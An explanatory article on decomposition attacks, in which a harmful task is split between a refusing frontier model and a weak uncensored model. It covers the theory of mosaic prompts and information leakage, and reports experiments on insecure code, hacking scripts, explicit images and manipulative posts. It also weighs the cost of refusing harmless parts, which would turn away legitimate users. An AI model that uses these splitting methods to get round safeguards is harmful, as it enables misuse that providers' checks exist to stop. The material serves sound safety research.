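# Splitting harmful tasks across several individually safe language models

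## Refusal training and the idea of splitting a harmful task

A large language model is a program that produces text, code or actions in reply to written requests. Companies that offer these models use refusal training to make them decline requests the models judge harmful, such as a request for help breaking into someone's computer. Decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks, solving these separately and combining the results. A person who wants help with a task that a model would refuse can try to get it through decomposition, without showing the whole task to a model that would decline it. For developers and governments, this raises the practical question of whether training each model separately to refuse is enough to prevent misuse.

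### What refusal training judges

Traditional refusal training teaches a model to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to comply fully with safe prompts and decline unsafe ones. The decision depended heavily on the intent implied by the wording, which made it brittle. In one of the paper's examples, two prompts asked for exactly the same technical information, but OpenAI's o3 model answered one fully and refused the other, which merely sounded more malicious.

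Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5 in 2025, is to judge the answer rather than the request. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*, so an answer earns nothing if it is clearly unsafe and little if it is unhelpful. The model also learns to answer in part, giving general guidance without the details a wrongdoer would need. In OpenAI's controlled comparison, this improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. But each score still covers only one answer to one prompt, so an answer that is harmless by itself gets a high *s*, and training rewards the model for giving it.

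According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, and it rarely has information about the user's intent or what the user will do with the answer. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, by Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reports that most services also use stateless defences, which judge only the current request. A model can judge a request in light of earlier turns in the same conversation, but it does not ordinarily take account of the user's other conversations, least of all those with another company's model.

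### Why relying on refusals looked reasonable

The argument for relying on refusals is that seriously dangerous tasks tend to be difficult. Only a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can carry them out, and developers train frontier models to refuse them. A weak model, meaning a less capable one that complies with harmful requests, will do them badly. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) describe this reasoning in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* in order to argue against it. They grant that, in principle, following it means that developers release only safe models.

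The reasoning holds up fairly well for single models. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that can operate software such as databases and file stores, and tested seven safety-trained agents on them. When given each task whole, six of the seven refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks, and none of those six completed more than 2.8%. The researchers also tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its refusals removed. It refused none of the tasks but completed none, and it passed only 5.9% of the intermediate checks. All seven safety-trained agents passed more of these checks, even though most of them refused nearly every task.

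However, an 8-billion-parameter model is an undemanding test, and the premise that only frontier models can do the most dangerous work will hold only for a limited time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared closed models, available only through a company's own service, with open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone may download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*) put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026, and the gap in general capability at four months in May. A model considered weak today may well outperform the frontier models of a year ago, so the range of tasks that only a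 refusing model can do keeps changing.

### Dividing the work between two models

The argument is flawed even when the capability gap is wide, because it assumes that one model must have both the skill to do a harmful task and the willingness to comply. Jones and colleagues point out that many harmful tasks combine parts that are hard but harmless with parts that are easy but objectionable. An attacker can send the hard, harmless parts to the frontier model and the easy, objectionable ones to the weak model, so the frontier model doesn't have to comply with an objectionable request and the weak model doesn't have to do anything hard.

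As a harmless example, suppose a quiz organiser has set up a frontier model to explain any clue but not to state the answer to the final question. The final question is which composer was born in the same year as Charles Darwin, in the city where the Elbphilharmonie concert hall now stands. A contestant also has a small model on a laptop that will answer anything but is weak on history and geography. The frontier model refuses to answer the question, and the small model guesses wrong. So the contestant asks the frontier model where the Elbphilharmonie is and, in a new conversation, when Darwin was born. It answers Hamburg and 1809. Given these two facts, the small model only has to check a list of composers with their birthplaces and dates, and it answers "Felix Mendelssohn". The contestant now has the answer, although the frontier model supplied only the location of a landmark and a date.

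Here a person thought up the two questions. The weak model can also do this itself, as Jones and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. The weak model is then the orchestrator, which keeps the whole goal, asks for help with parts of it and combines the answers. The frontier model is the consultant, which answers separate questions without being told the goal. Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues use these two terms in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) and say that the division "separates intent from expertise". The consultant may supply no more than a calculation or a short routine, and a request for that resembles ordinary technical work.

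Not every harmful task can be split this way. If the difficult part reveals its purpose, the frontier model can refuse it, and if the objectionable part takes real skill, the weak model will fail at it. Sun and colleagues include a task in their test set only if the protected service must refuse it as a whole and the attacker's own model cannot complete it alone. The task must also divide into requests that a safeguard should allow when it sees each one in isolation, and no single answer can be enough to complete the whole task. Kothamasu and colleagues also designed their tasks to be divisible. Both collections show that such tasks exist in some number and variety, but not what share they make up of the tasks real attackers want to do.

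### Where weak models come from

The pairing needs a model that will do the objectionable part, and such models are easy to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. AISI calls refusal training in particular "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. A company that runs a closed model can also monitor its use, ban users and withdraw the model. These measures all depend on control over access, which the developer of an open-weight model gives up on release. For example, OpenAI could not recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

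10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uploads of models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. The monthly rate rose from about 89 before November 2025 to about 338 afterwards. Other users had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, so deleting one upload does little to remove the model from circulation. About 41% of the entries have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or a consumer graphics card. These figures are a rough indication of scale, because they count uploads rather than distinct models and depend on an automatic classifier. They also give little evidence of what people want the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 public applications using such models, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest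 as ambiguous.

Some open-weight models refuse few harmful requests to begin with. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Recent open-weight models also seldom refused in AISI's own cyber tests.

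### How splitting differs from a jailbreak

Splitting a harmful task across models works differently from a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. For example, the user might wrap the request in fiction or keep pressing for it over a long conversation. A jailbreak succeeds only when the safeguard fails, because the protected model itself produces the forbidden content.

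Pure decomposition requires no such failure. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) observes that the attacker does not need to trick the model, because each question is harmless on its own. In the quiz, the frontier model followed its instructions throughout. A person who splits a harmful task may well be violating the provider's usage policies, which apply to people, but the model has done what its developer trained it to do. Jones and colleagues can therefore argue that even a perfectly aligned frontier model, one that never produces a malicious output, may enable harm. They add that the risk would persist for a system that nobody could jailbreak.

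If that is right, neither progress against jailbreaks nor a better filter on individual requests helps in the pure case. Harmless users ask for the same pieces of help, and Sun and colleagues argue that no filter can tell an attacker's request from a harmless user's by reading it in isolation. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that progress against jailbreaks even makes splitting more attractive, because direct attacks are becoming harder. They do not measure this trend, but the incentive is plausible.

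Some experiments depart from the pure case. In the benchmark by Kothamasu and colleagues, the agent carries out every step itself, including the damaging one, instead of leaving that step to a separate weak model. Its instructions omit the details that would reveal the harm. Three safety filters, each shown one subtask at a time, labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless, but the agent still performs the harmful action, which is quite different from explaining a quiz clue. Terminology also varies. Russinovich and colleagues use the term "task-level jailbreak" for an earlier method that splits a task, gives the parts to one model and combines the answers.

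### One model, copies of one model, and different models

Studies of splitting also differ in which models take part, and a result from one arrangement does not automatically hold in another.

The simplest arrangement is to give a single model the task in pieces. Kothamasu and colleagues tested this by clearing the conversation history after every subtask. The six agents that had refused nearly all of the whole tasks refused between 5.5% and 16.6% when the tasks were split, and completed between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had refused only 23.8% of the whole tasks. Splitting them cut its refusals to 1.8% and raised its completions from 15.7% to 32.0%. When agents failed at a split task, it was mostly because they could not operate the software, and seldom because they refused. These large effects show how closely refusals depend on seeing the whole task, but not what a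 second model would add, since each agent worked alone. An attacker with only one model also needs every piece to be acceptable to that model, and has to do any plainly objectionable step by hand, however trivial it is.

Jones and colleagues treat using several copies of the same model as equivalent to using one. In the quiz, ten copies of the frontier model will all decline to name the composer, and ten copies of the small model will do no better than one. Spreading questions over several sessions or accounts gives the attacker no ability that the single model lacked, though it does affect how much of the pattern a provider can see, which matters a great deal for monitoring. Jones and colleagues also mention a separate worry that many copies of one model could dominate a social media platform on which a single copy would have little impact.

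Combining different models can let an attacker complete more tasks if the models have complementary strengths. A weak model can do the easy steps that a strong model refuses, and the strong model can do the steps that are too hard for the weak one. One model might also have tools, information or specialist knowledge that another lacks, and Jones and colleagues expect that attackers could exploit these differences too. An attacker could therefore benefit from combining two models that refuse equally well. A developer cannot settle at release whether a model can be misused in combination with others, because every model that any company releases afterwards creates new combinations.

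## Why permitted answers can add up to a refused one

The idea that permitted acts can add up to a forbidden one is older than language models. In one of Isaac Asimov's robot stories, the laws built into every robot forbid it to harm humans, but several robots together poison a person through acts that each look innocent. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) cites this plot as a forerunner of its argument about language models.

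### What a filter on separate texts cannot guarantee

Their subject is the filter, a rule that checks each text going into or coming out of a model. If *P* is the set of texts that the provider permits, the filter *f* leaves a permitted text alone and replaces any other with a permitted one, such as "I am unable to answer":

*f*(*x*) = *x* if *x* is in *P*; otherwise *f*(*x*) = *x*′, where *x*′ is in *P*.

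A model's own refusals have much the same form when the model judges one request at a time.

Some of the paper's results concern a single text. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so no filter can recognise every harmful program. Strictly, this applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A second result covers texts of limited length. If a model can write in any encoding the user describes, every harmless-looking output could be an encoded forbidden text, so a filter without access to the encoding must permit everything or nothing. This result is about outputs, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues later found computational obstacles to filtering harmful prompts as well.

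The argument about splitting is simpler, and it applies to every filter of this form, even one that only looks for listed words. A forbidden text *w* consists of expressions *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ and a structure *S* that specifies how they fit together, so *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ). In the quiz from the previous section, *w* is the composer's name, the expressions are "Hamburg" and "1809", and *S* is the contestant's knowledge that the answer is the composer born in that place and year. The filter checks the expressions one at a time, without access to *S*. Even if it enforces *P* without error, the contestant still gets *w* by combining the expressions outside the filter. Glukhov and colleagues call requests split in this way mosaic prompts.

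Even if a provider permits only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no", a user can single out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰) with twenty questions. With enough questions, the user could in principle recover any text, provided the filter on questions lets them through. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, adds that a user can spread the parts of a task over several conversations, accounts or publicly available models, so no single filter has the full context.

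The argument has a serious limit, which the 2023 paper acknowledges. Any useful model must be allowed to output the letters of the alphabet, and those letters can be combined into any forbidden text. But someone who knows which letters to ask for, and in what order, already has the text and learns nothing from the model. The argument therefore shows that safety can't be guaranteed, but not how much danger remains. The 2024 version acknowledges that its analysis covers worst cases and calls for research on attackers with limited ability.

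### The smallest possible case

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives an example with three capabilities. Suppose *u*₁ and *u*₂ are harmless, *f* is forbidden, and anyone who has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ can obtain *f*. One agent has only *u*₁ and another has only *u*₂. Neither can reach *f* alone, so each passes a separate safety check, but together they can reach it. Spera proves that no smaller example exists, and that the problem can arise only when some capability requires at least two others at once.

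*Runaway Reaction* (2026) treats skills as sets of capabilities and proves that if a combination of skills is safe, so is each skill in it, because the combination can do everything that the separate skills can. Safe skills can still form an unsafe combination, so a developer learns more from testing the combination than from testing each skill separately.

Spera grants that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known of the same effect, and security researchers have studied for decades how users combine limited permissions into greater ones. He also found that 42.6% of about 900 recorded runs of tasks using several software tools contained a step that needed more than one earlier result. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure is weak evidence about harmful ones, but it suggests that the structure the argument needs is not unusual.

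### Measuring what an attacker learns

To separate the alphabet case from a serious one, a theory has to measure how much the attacker gains. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a measure for an "inferential adversary". This attacker only wants to become better at answering a forbidden question and, unlike someone attempting a jailbreak, needs no forbidden output.

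Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker's own model gives to the correct answer before it consults the protected model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

*IIL* = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

Suppose the small model in the quiz gives Mendelssohn a probability of 0.1 at first and 0.9 once it has the city and the year. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but it leaves the contestant almost as ignorant as before, and the factor *p*₁ reduces the leakage to about 0.02. Someone who already knows the answer starts at *p*₀ = 1 and stays there, so the leakage is zero, and the letters of the alphabet therefore don't count as leakage.

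The measure works best when the correct answer is known and the attacker's model can assign it a probability, as in a multiple-choice test. The general definition adds up the leakage over every answer the provider considers dangerous. For a task such as writing a working program, nobody could list all those answers, so the formula is more useful for thinking about the risk than for calculating it.

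### What a guarantee would cost

Glukhov and colleagues define a defence, which they call an information censorship mechanism, that keeps the expected leakage below a chosen limit *ε* for any *k* questions the attacker asks and any prior beliefs within a specified range. Checking every set of *k* questions is impractical, so they prove that if a mechanism limits the leakage from each answer to *ε*, the total leakage is at most *kε* plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another.

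That last term can account for all of the leakage. Suppose the secret is a single digit. One answer gives a random digit, and another gives the last digit of the sum of the secret and that random digit. Each answer alone leaks nothing about the secret. Anyone who has both can recover the secret by subtraction, so the total leakage is ln 10, about 2.3. The extra term vanishes and the total stays within *kε* only when the answers are suitably independent.

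The paper also constructs a mechanism that satisfies the limit, adapted from a method that protects people who answer sensitive surveys. With probability *t* the provider returns the model's real answer, and otherwise it returns a safe text, such as an empty one. If the worst single answer would leak 2 units and the limit is 0.1, *t* must be 0.05, so the model answers one question in twenty on average. If the safe texts are useless to ordinary users, those users lose 95% of the service's value wherever the provider applies the mechanism. After twenty questions, the guaranteed limit on the total leak has risen to 2 (20 × 0.1), as much as one unprotected answer could leak.

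A more general theorem caps what an ordinary user can learn under any mechanism of this type, so this loss is not only due to a crude mechanism. The cap is low when the knowledge the user wants largely overlaps with what the provider is trying to withhold, and it can be high when the two have little to do with each other. Limiting leakage would barely affect someone asking for a soup recipe, but it would noticeably affect a security engineer asking how a kind of flaw works.

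*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* compares this problem with the history of data privacy. Removing names from a data set seemed sufficient until researchers identified people by combining several data sets. The response was differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that no individual's data affects them much. The problem is harder for language models. A statistician needs only the average, so noise can hide individual records while largely preserving the useful result. With a language model, the fact that helps an attacker is often the same fact an ordinary user wants.

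### Whether better models make it worse

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, ask what happens as models improve. Their harmless example is a robotics project that someone divides into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They compare two risks that the combined answers will be harmful: *R*, when the answers come from the deployed model, and *R*\*, when they come from an ideal model that reproduces its training data's distribution of answers perfectly. For *k* questions, they prove that

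|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2),

where Δ measures how far the deployed model still is from the ideal one on permitted questions. Larger models usually have a smaller Δ. If the training data already contains the scattered ingredients of something harmful, a better model will therefore come closer to the risk in the data. The theorem does not say that the risk must rise with every improvement, and the paper is clear about that.

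The bound is a weak source of actual figures. Since both risks lie between 0 and 1, it is informative only when the right-hand side is below 1, which for five questions means a Δ below 0.4. Δ covers a complete answer, so for an answer of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the average excess per token would have to be under 0.0008. Refusal training also moves a model away from its training data on purpose, which appears in the theorem only as a larger Δ. The theorem is best taken as a reason to expect that general progress makes permitted answers more useful to everyone, including attackers.

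### An attacker who can choose between models

So far the attacker has had one protected model to question. Jones and colleagues give the attacker a set of models *M*. Each model *m* in the set turns a prompt *x* into an output *o* = *m*(*x*). A test *r* defines success: *r*(*o*) = 1 if the output is the harmful thing the attacker wants, and 0 if not. Before turn *n*, the attacker has a transcript *τ* of all the earlier models, prompts and outputs, and uses it to choose the next model and the next prompt:

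*a*(*M*, *τ*, *r*) = (*x*ₙ, *m*ₙ).

The attacker wins as soon as an output passes the test and loses after *N* failed rounds. Under this definition, the weak model can produce the winning output instead of the frontier model, using the transcript at the last turn. This covers a wider range of tasks than the 2023 argument, in which one filtered model had to supply every part.

The definition also assumes that the attacker has the test *r*. This is often realistic for a computer program, because the attacker can run it to see whether it works. It is much less realistic when checking the result requires a laboratory or an expert, and an attacker might then have a wrong answer without knowing it.

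The question only makes sense if the attacker is also limited in ability. A person who can already write the harmful output could ask a model to copy it. As in the alphabet problem, this would formally count as misuse even though the model contributed nothing, and a combination of models would do no better than one. Jones and colleagues describe two situations in which attackers are limited. In the first, which they mainly study, the attack has to run automatically, so a person must fix a single strategy in advance and cannot step in to solve the difficult parts. In the second, the models are better at the task than any human. Later experiments apply the same principle by counting only tasks that the weak model fails without help.

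### An example with numbers

Suppose someone wants a crossword that insults a colleague. The task has two parts: constructing a valid grid, which is hard but harmless, and writing the insulting clues, which is easier but objectionable. The frontier model constructs a good grid with probability 0.9 and always refuses to write the clues. The weak model manages the grid with probability 0.05 and the clues with probability 0.5. (All these figures are invented.)

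| Who does the work | Grid | Clues | Whole crossword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model alone | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak model alone | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Frontier model for the grid, weak model for the clues | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The pair succeeds 18 times as often as the weak model alone. The misuse uplift, which is the attacker's success rate with the frontier model's help minus the rate with the weak model alone, is 0.425. A safety test of either model alone would measure a success rate of at most 2.5%. Jones and colleagues measured gaps of this kind in experiments.

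Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one part is independent of success at the other. If the figures for each part are right but the successes tend to coincide or to exclude each other, the pair's result can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.50, and the weak model's own result anywhere from 0 to 0.05. The uplift is at least 0.35 in every case, so such dependence hardly matters here.

It matters far more if the weak model's 0.5 does not apply to the frontier model's grids. If the weak model can write clues only for simple grids, its success rate on the elaborate ones it now receives might fall to 0.1, and the pair would then succeed with probability 0.09. Or a well-made grid might make the clues easier to write, and a rate of 0.8 would give 0.72. The calculation should therefore use the weak model's success rate when it works from the frontier model's answer. There is evidence that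 this rate can't be assumed from solo performance, since Russinovich and colleagues found that two weak models with equal scores on their own can differ in how much they gain from a consultant.

With three independent attempts at the whole task, the pair's chance of success rises to about 0.83 and the weak model's to 0.07. Splitting the work more finely makes each request look more innocent, but it also adds steps that can fail. If the attacker has to divide the hard work into ten parts, each with a 0.9 chance of success, all ten will succeed only about 35% of the time unless the attacker can spot and repeat the failures.

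### Refusing the harmless parts as well

If the frontier model also refused to construct any crossword grid, the attacker in the example would be back at 0.025. But the model would also turn away everyone else who wants a crossword, and they greatly outnumber the attackers.

Sun and colleagues measured this trade-off. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse as a whole, which require 365 separate pieces of functionality, and collected 11,393 requests from harmless users for the same pieces. A provider can stop a task by withholding just one of its pieces, ideally the one that the fewest other people want. Even so, stopping all 91 tasks meant denying 17.5% of the harmless requests, and stopping a quarter of the tasks meant denying 2.2%. These figures assume an ideal defender who recognises exactly which piece each request would supply but cannot tell an attacker's request from a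 harmless one. A real filter would also make mistakes in recognising the pieces.

Whether a 17.5% refusal rate is too high depends on how many people ask for such pieces. If they account for 1% of harmless requests, the provider would refuse fewer than two in every thousand harmless requests overall. But those refusals would fall almost entirely on people doing technical work in the affected field, and they would increase as the list of tasks grew beyond the current 91. Russinovich and colleagues warn that tightening restrictions indiscriminately would block broad classes of legitimate technical help. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that can only explain information well, for instance by summarising server logs. It could prepare difficult material for a weak model, but it could also help developers repair faults and notice attacks. They suggest weighing each capability's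 benefits against its risks, which is sensible but doesn't give the provider a rule to follow.

Refusing some of the parts, or answering them incompletely, may not be enough to stop an attacker. Liao and colleagues had a model divide each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-sounding questions and put the questions to eight other models. On average, these models refused 3.2% of the questions outright and 7.2% in part. DeepSeek's chat model refused the most outright (11.1%), and its combined answers were less useful to the attacker than most. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% outright but 19.2% in part, and its combined answers were still among the more useful. Liao and colleagues conclude that a partial refusal can leave enough information for another model to use. The models differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it casts some doubt on OpenAI's approach of training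 GPT-5 to give partial answers.

A provider could also refuse only the parts that suggest a harmful purpose. That would inconvenience ordinary users less, but it would miss nearly all the subtasks in the benchmark by Kothamasu and colleagues, which safety filters labelled harmless.

### Tasks that do not divide well

Splitting a harmful task does not always produce such clean parts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined 300 decompositions of 100 harmful requests and found that 161 (53.7%) contained at least one fragment with a safety-relevant cue. A model could have noticed these cues, but they did not oblige it to refuse, and a more careful split might have removed some of them.

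Other tasks are hard to split because of their content. Glukhov and colleagues observed that some questions are purely factual, such as a request for a single threshold value. No simpler facts lead to the answer, so the only useful sub-question is the forbidden question itself. Their attacking model also struggled with questions about a specific piece of code, because it asked about variables in the program without including the program. The protected model could only reply that it had no code to examine. A more capable attacking model would presumably include the code, but the purely factual question would still be impossible to split.

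Putting the answers back together can also fail. Of the 491 programming tasks that Sun and colleagues screened, only 262 survived the full procedure. The weak model produced a properly formed plan for every task, but for the others the pieces or the assembled program did not work. As an estimate for harmful tasks in general, this 53% is probably too high in one respect, because the researchers had specified every task as a set of separate outputs, and too low in another, because the weak model could send each request only once and could not revise it after seeing the answers. Russinovich and colleagues did allow repeated consultation, but no pairing of models could solve seven of the cybersecurity exercises they tried. Splitting helps least when the hard part is seeing how the pieces fit together, because the weak model still has to do that work.

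## The first experiments pairing a refusing model with a weak one

Jones and colleagues, at UC Berkeley, released their experiments in June 2024 and published a final version with the same results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They asked whether an attacker with both a frontier model and a weak model can complete harmful tasks that neither model completes alone. Their frontier models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from least to most capable) and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. Their weak models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and larger Mixtral 8x7B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5.

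Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the success rates don't measure today's risk. The study still matters because it separated the effect of splitting a task from that of adding a second model, and because later researchers, including Russinovich and colleagues, built on it.

### Two ways of dividing the work

In the first design, which Jones and colleagues call manual decomposition, a person decides how to divide the task, as in the crossword example from the previous section. The frontier model does its part first, and the weak model then alters the result to make it harmful.

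For tasks that a person can't easily see how to divide, the researchers used automated decomposition. The weak model proposes three harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one, the frontier model solves them, and the weak model then attempts the original task with those solutions as examples. For the crossword, the weak model might propose a puzzle for a colleague's retirement party and two others like it, and then imitate the results. The solutions don't have to fit together because they aren't parts of the final product, but the weak model must do the whole harmful task itself.

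The researchers fixed the steps of both designs in advance, so the weak model could not ask a follow-up question or send back a solution that didn't work.

### Two controls

A pair of models may succeed more often than either model given a single prompt just because the task was split. A model may refuse a whole task but accept its parts, or may work better in small steps. Jones and colleagues therefore ran two controls. In one, a single model received the whole task in one prompt. In the other, a single model did all the steps that the pair had shared.

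The second control differs from the paired attack only in which model does the hard, harmless part, so any difference in success between them comes from adding the other model. The difference between the two controls is the effect of splitting alone. An attacker who has only the weak model can use whichever method works better, so misuse uplift should be measured against the higher of the weak model's two control scores.

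### Insecure code

The first task was to write a program that works normally but contains a deliberate security flaw. An attacker might contribute such a program to an open-source project and exploit the flaw later. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced course and name three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 cases. In the paired attack, the frontier model wrote a program without being told about the flaw, and the weak model then edited it to add the flaw. The table gives each arrangement's success rate.

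| Weak model | One prompt | Splitting alone | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

Opus and Sonnet scored zero in both controls, and Haiku reached 3.0% by splitting. Llama 2 70B showed the clearest uplift, rising from 3.3% when splitting alone to 42.7% with Opus. It refused 46.3% of the whole tasks, but only 3.0% when it edited a program it had written itself. Splitting alone still raised its success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, because it lacked the skill that Opus supplied.

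The other gains were smaller. Mistral 7B roughly doubled its success rate with Opus, from 24.3% to 49.7%. Mixtral gained only six points, from 25.3% to 31.3%. Each of Mixtral's two rates has a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of about 2.6 points, so the six-point gain could well be due to chance. With Haiku, Mixtral did slightly worse than with a single prompt. Splitting alone lowered Mixtral's score to 16.3%. Opus added 15 points over that control, but the single prompt is the more relevant baseline because an attacker would have used it instead.

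These figures also affect what the study can claim about "safe" models. In the final version, Jones and colleagues call a model safe with respect to a task if it fails to accomplish the task itself. They reject defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce malicious outputs, because that would make a spell-checker unsafe for correcting a harmful text and a frontier model safe however much harm it made possible in combination with others. By their definition, Opus and Llama 2 70B were both safe for nearly all the insecure-code cases. Mistral 7B and Mixtral were not, since each completed about a quarter of the cases from one prompt. Pairing therefore made these two models more useful for harm, but they were already usable for it alone. It is also unclear from the overall rates how many of a pair's successes were on cases that the weak model could already do.

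### Images, hacking scripts and manipulative posts

The next table gives the results for the other three tasks, again as percentages. Stable Diffusion was paired with DALL-E 3, and the weak language models were paired with Opus. Neither frontier model alone exceeded 1.5% on any of these tasks.

| Task | Weak model | One prompt | Splitting alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
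| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| Explicit images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion | 0.0 | 12.0 | 54.0 |
| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| Manipulative posts, one reader | Mistral 7B | 47.3 | 68.0 | 71.7 |
| Manipulative posts, two readers | Mistral 7B | 17.7 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

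For the images, Jones and colleagues used three sets of 100 captions describing invented scenes with adults. DALL-E 3 drew an ordinary version of each scene and Stable Diffusion edited it. An image counted as a success only if it was explicit, high in quality and faithful to the caption. Stable Diffusion often ignored parts of a caption when it drew the scene itself, but it could edit a good picture without spoiling it. The three combined rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers adjusted the requests to DALL-E 3 for the second and third sets to make editing easier. Companies forbid such images partly to protect their reputations, so this task is a mild example of harm. The researchers expected the consequences to become more serious as editing models improved, for instance if people used them to make images of specific individuals.

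The hacking scripts were the first test of automated decomposition. Claude 3 Opus wrote 130 tasks, each calling for a single program that attacks a described system. Mixtral succeeded on 14 of them (11%) from a single prompt and on 28 (22%) when given Opus's solutions to related tasks. Mistral 7B rose from three tasks to seven. The Llama 2 models could not be tested because Opus's solutions were too long for their context windows.

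Haiku refused the hacking tasks less consistently than the other two Claude models. It refused 85.4% of them when it received them whole and 55.4% when it also had its own solutions to related harmless tasks. With those solutions, its successes rose from five to 14 without any second model. Splitting alone can therefore help a model that has the skill and is held back mainly by its refusals. When Haiku solved the related tasks for Mixtral, the pair succeeded on 23 tasks, compared with 14 for Haiku splitting alone and 14 for Mixtral from one prompt. So the consultant does not have to be the most capable model available, and a developer that tests only its best model in combination with others could miss some of the risk.

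For the last task, the attacker had to write posts that would lower a reader's opinion of a particular American politician and that the reader was likely to engage with. The researchers ran 100 combinations of one reader and one politician, and another 100 in which each post targeted two readers at once. Every run produced three posts. GPT-4 simulated the readers, based on the posting histories of real accounts.

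For a single reader, splitting added 20.7 points and Opus added another 3.7, a gain that could be due to chance. For two readers, splitting added 7.6 points and Opus another 8.4. Jones and colleagues report Opus's gains as relative improvements of 5% and 33%, and suggest that pairing matters more when a task is harder. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two settings and one pair of models. The posting histories were so long that the researchers quickly reached the frontier model's usage limits, and they did not test other pairs.

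In their plain-language summary, Jones and colleagues write that combinations outperform individual models "sometimes by a factor of ten". That holds for Llama 2 70B on insecure code and for the images in unrealistic settings, where the weak model almost never succeeded without help. On the other two image sets, the pair succeeded 3.5 and 4.5 times as often as Stable Diffusion working alone on the split tasks. On the coding and posting tasks, when the weak model alone succeeded more than a tenth of the time, pairing at most roughly doubled its success rate.

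### Whether better models make pairing more effective

Jones and colleagues conclude that this kind of misuse will become more effective as either model improves. The evidence that a better weak model helps is fairly good. Paired with Opus, Llama 2 70B wrote insecure code more than four times as often as the 7B version. On the hacking scripts, Mixtral did better than Mistral 7B both alone and when paired with every version of Claude.

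One of two exceptions is Llama 2 13B, which did worse than the smaller 7B model with every version of Claude. The researchers suggest refusals as an explanation, since the Llama 2 models still had their refusal training. When paired with Opus, the 13B model refused 83.7% of the time and the 7B model 45.0%. When refusals are excluded, the 13B model succeeded about 25% of the time and the 7B model 18%, so the larger model did better, as expected. But the larger model still did worse with Haiku (14% against 20%) and Sonnet (9% against 16%). Refusals therefore account for much of the gap but perhaps not all of it. The 13B model had between four and 12 successes in each pairing, too few to settle the question. The refusal count is also rough, because the researchers treated any answer that did not begin like a program as a refusal.

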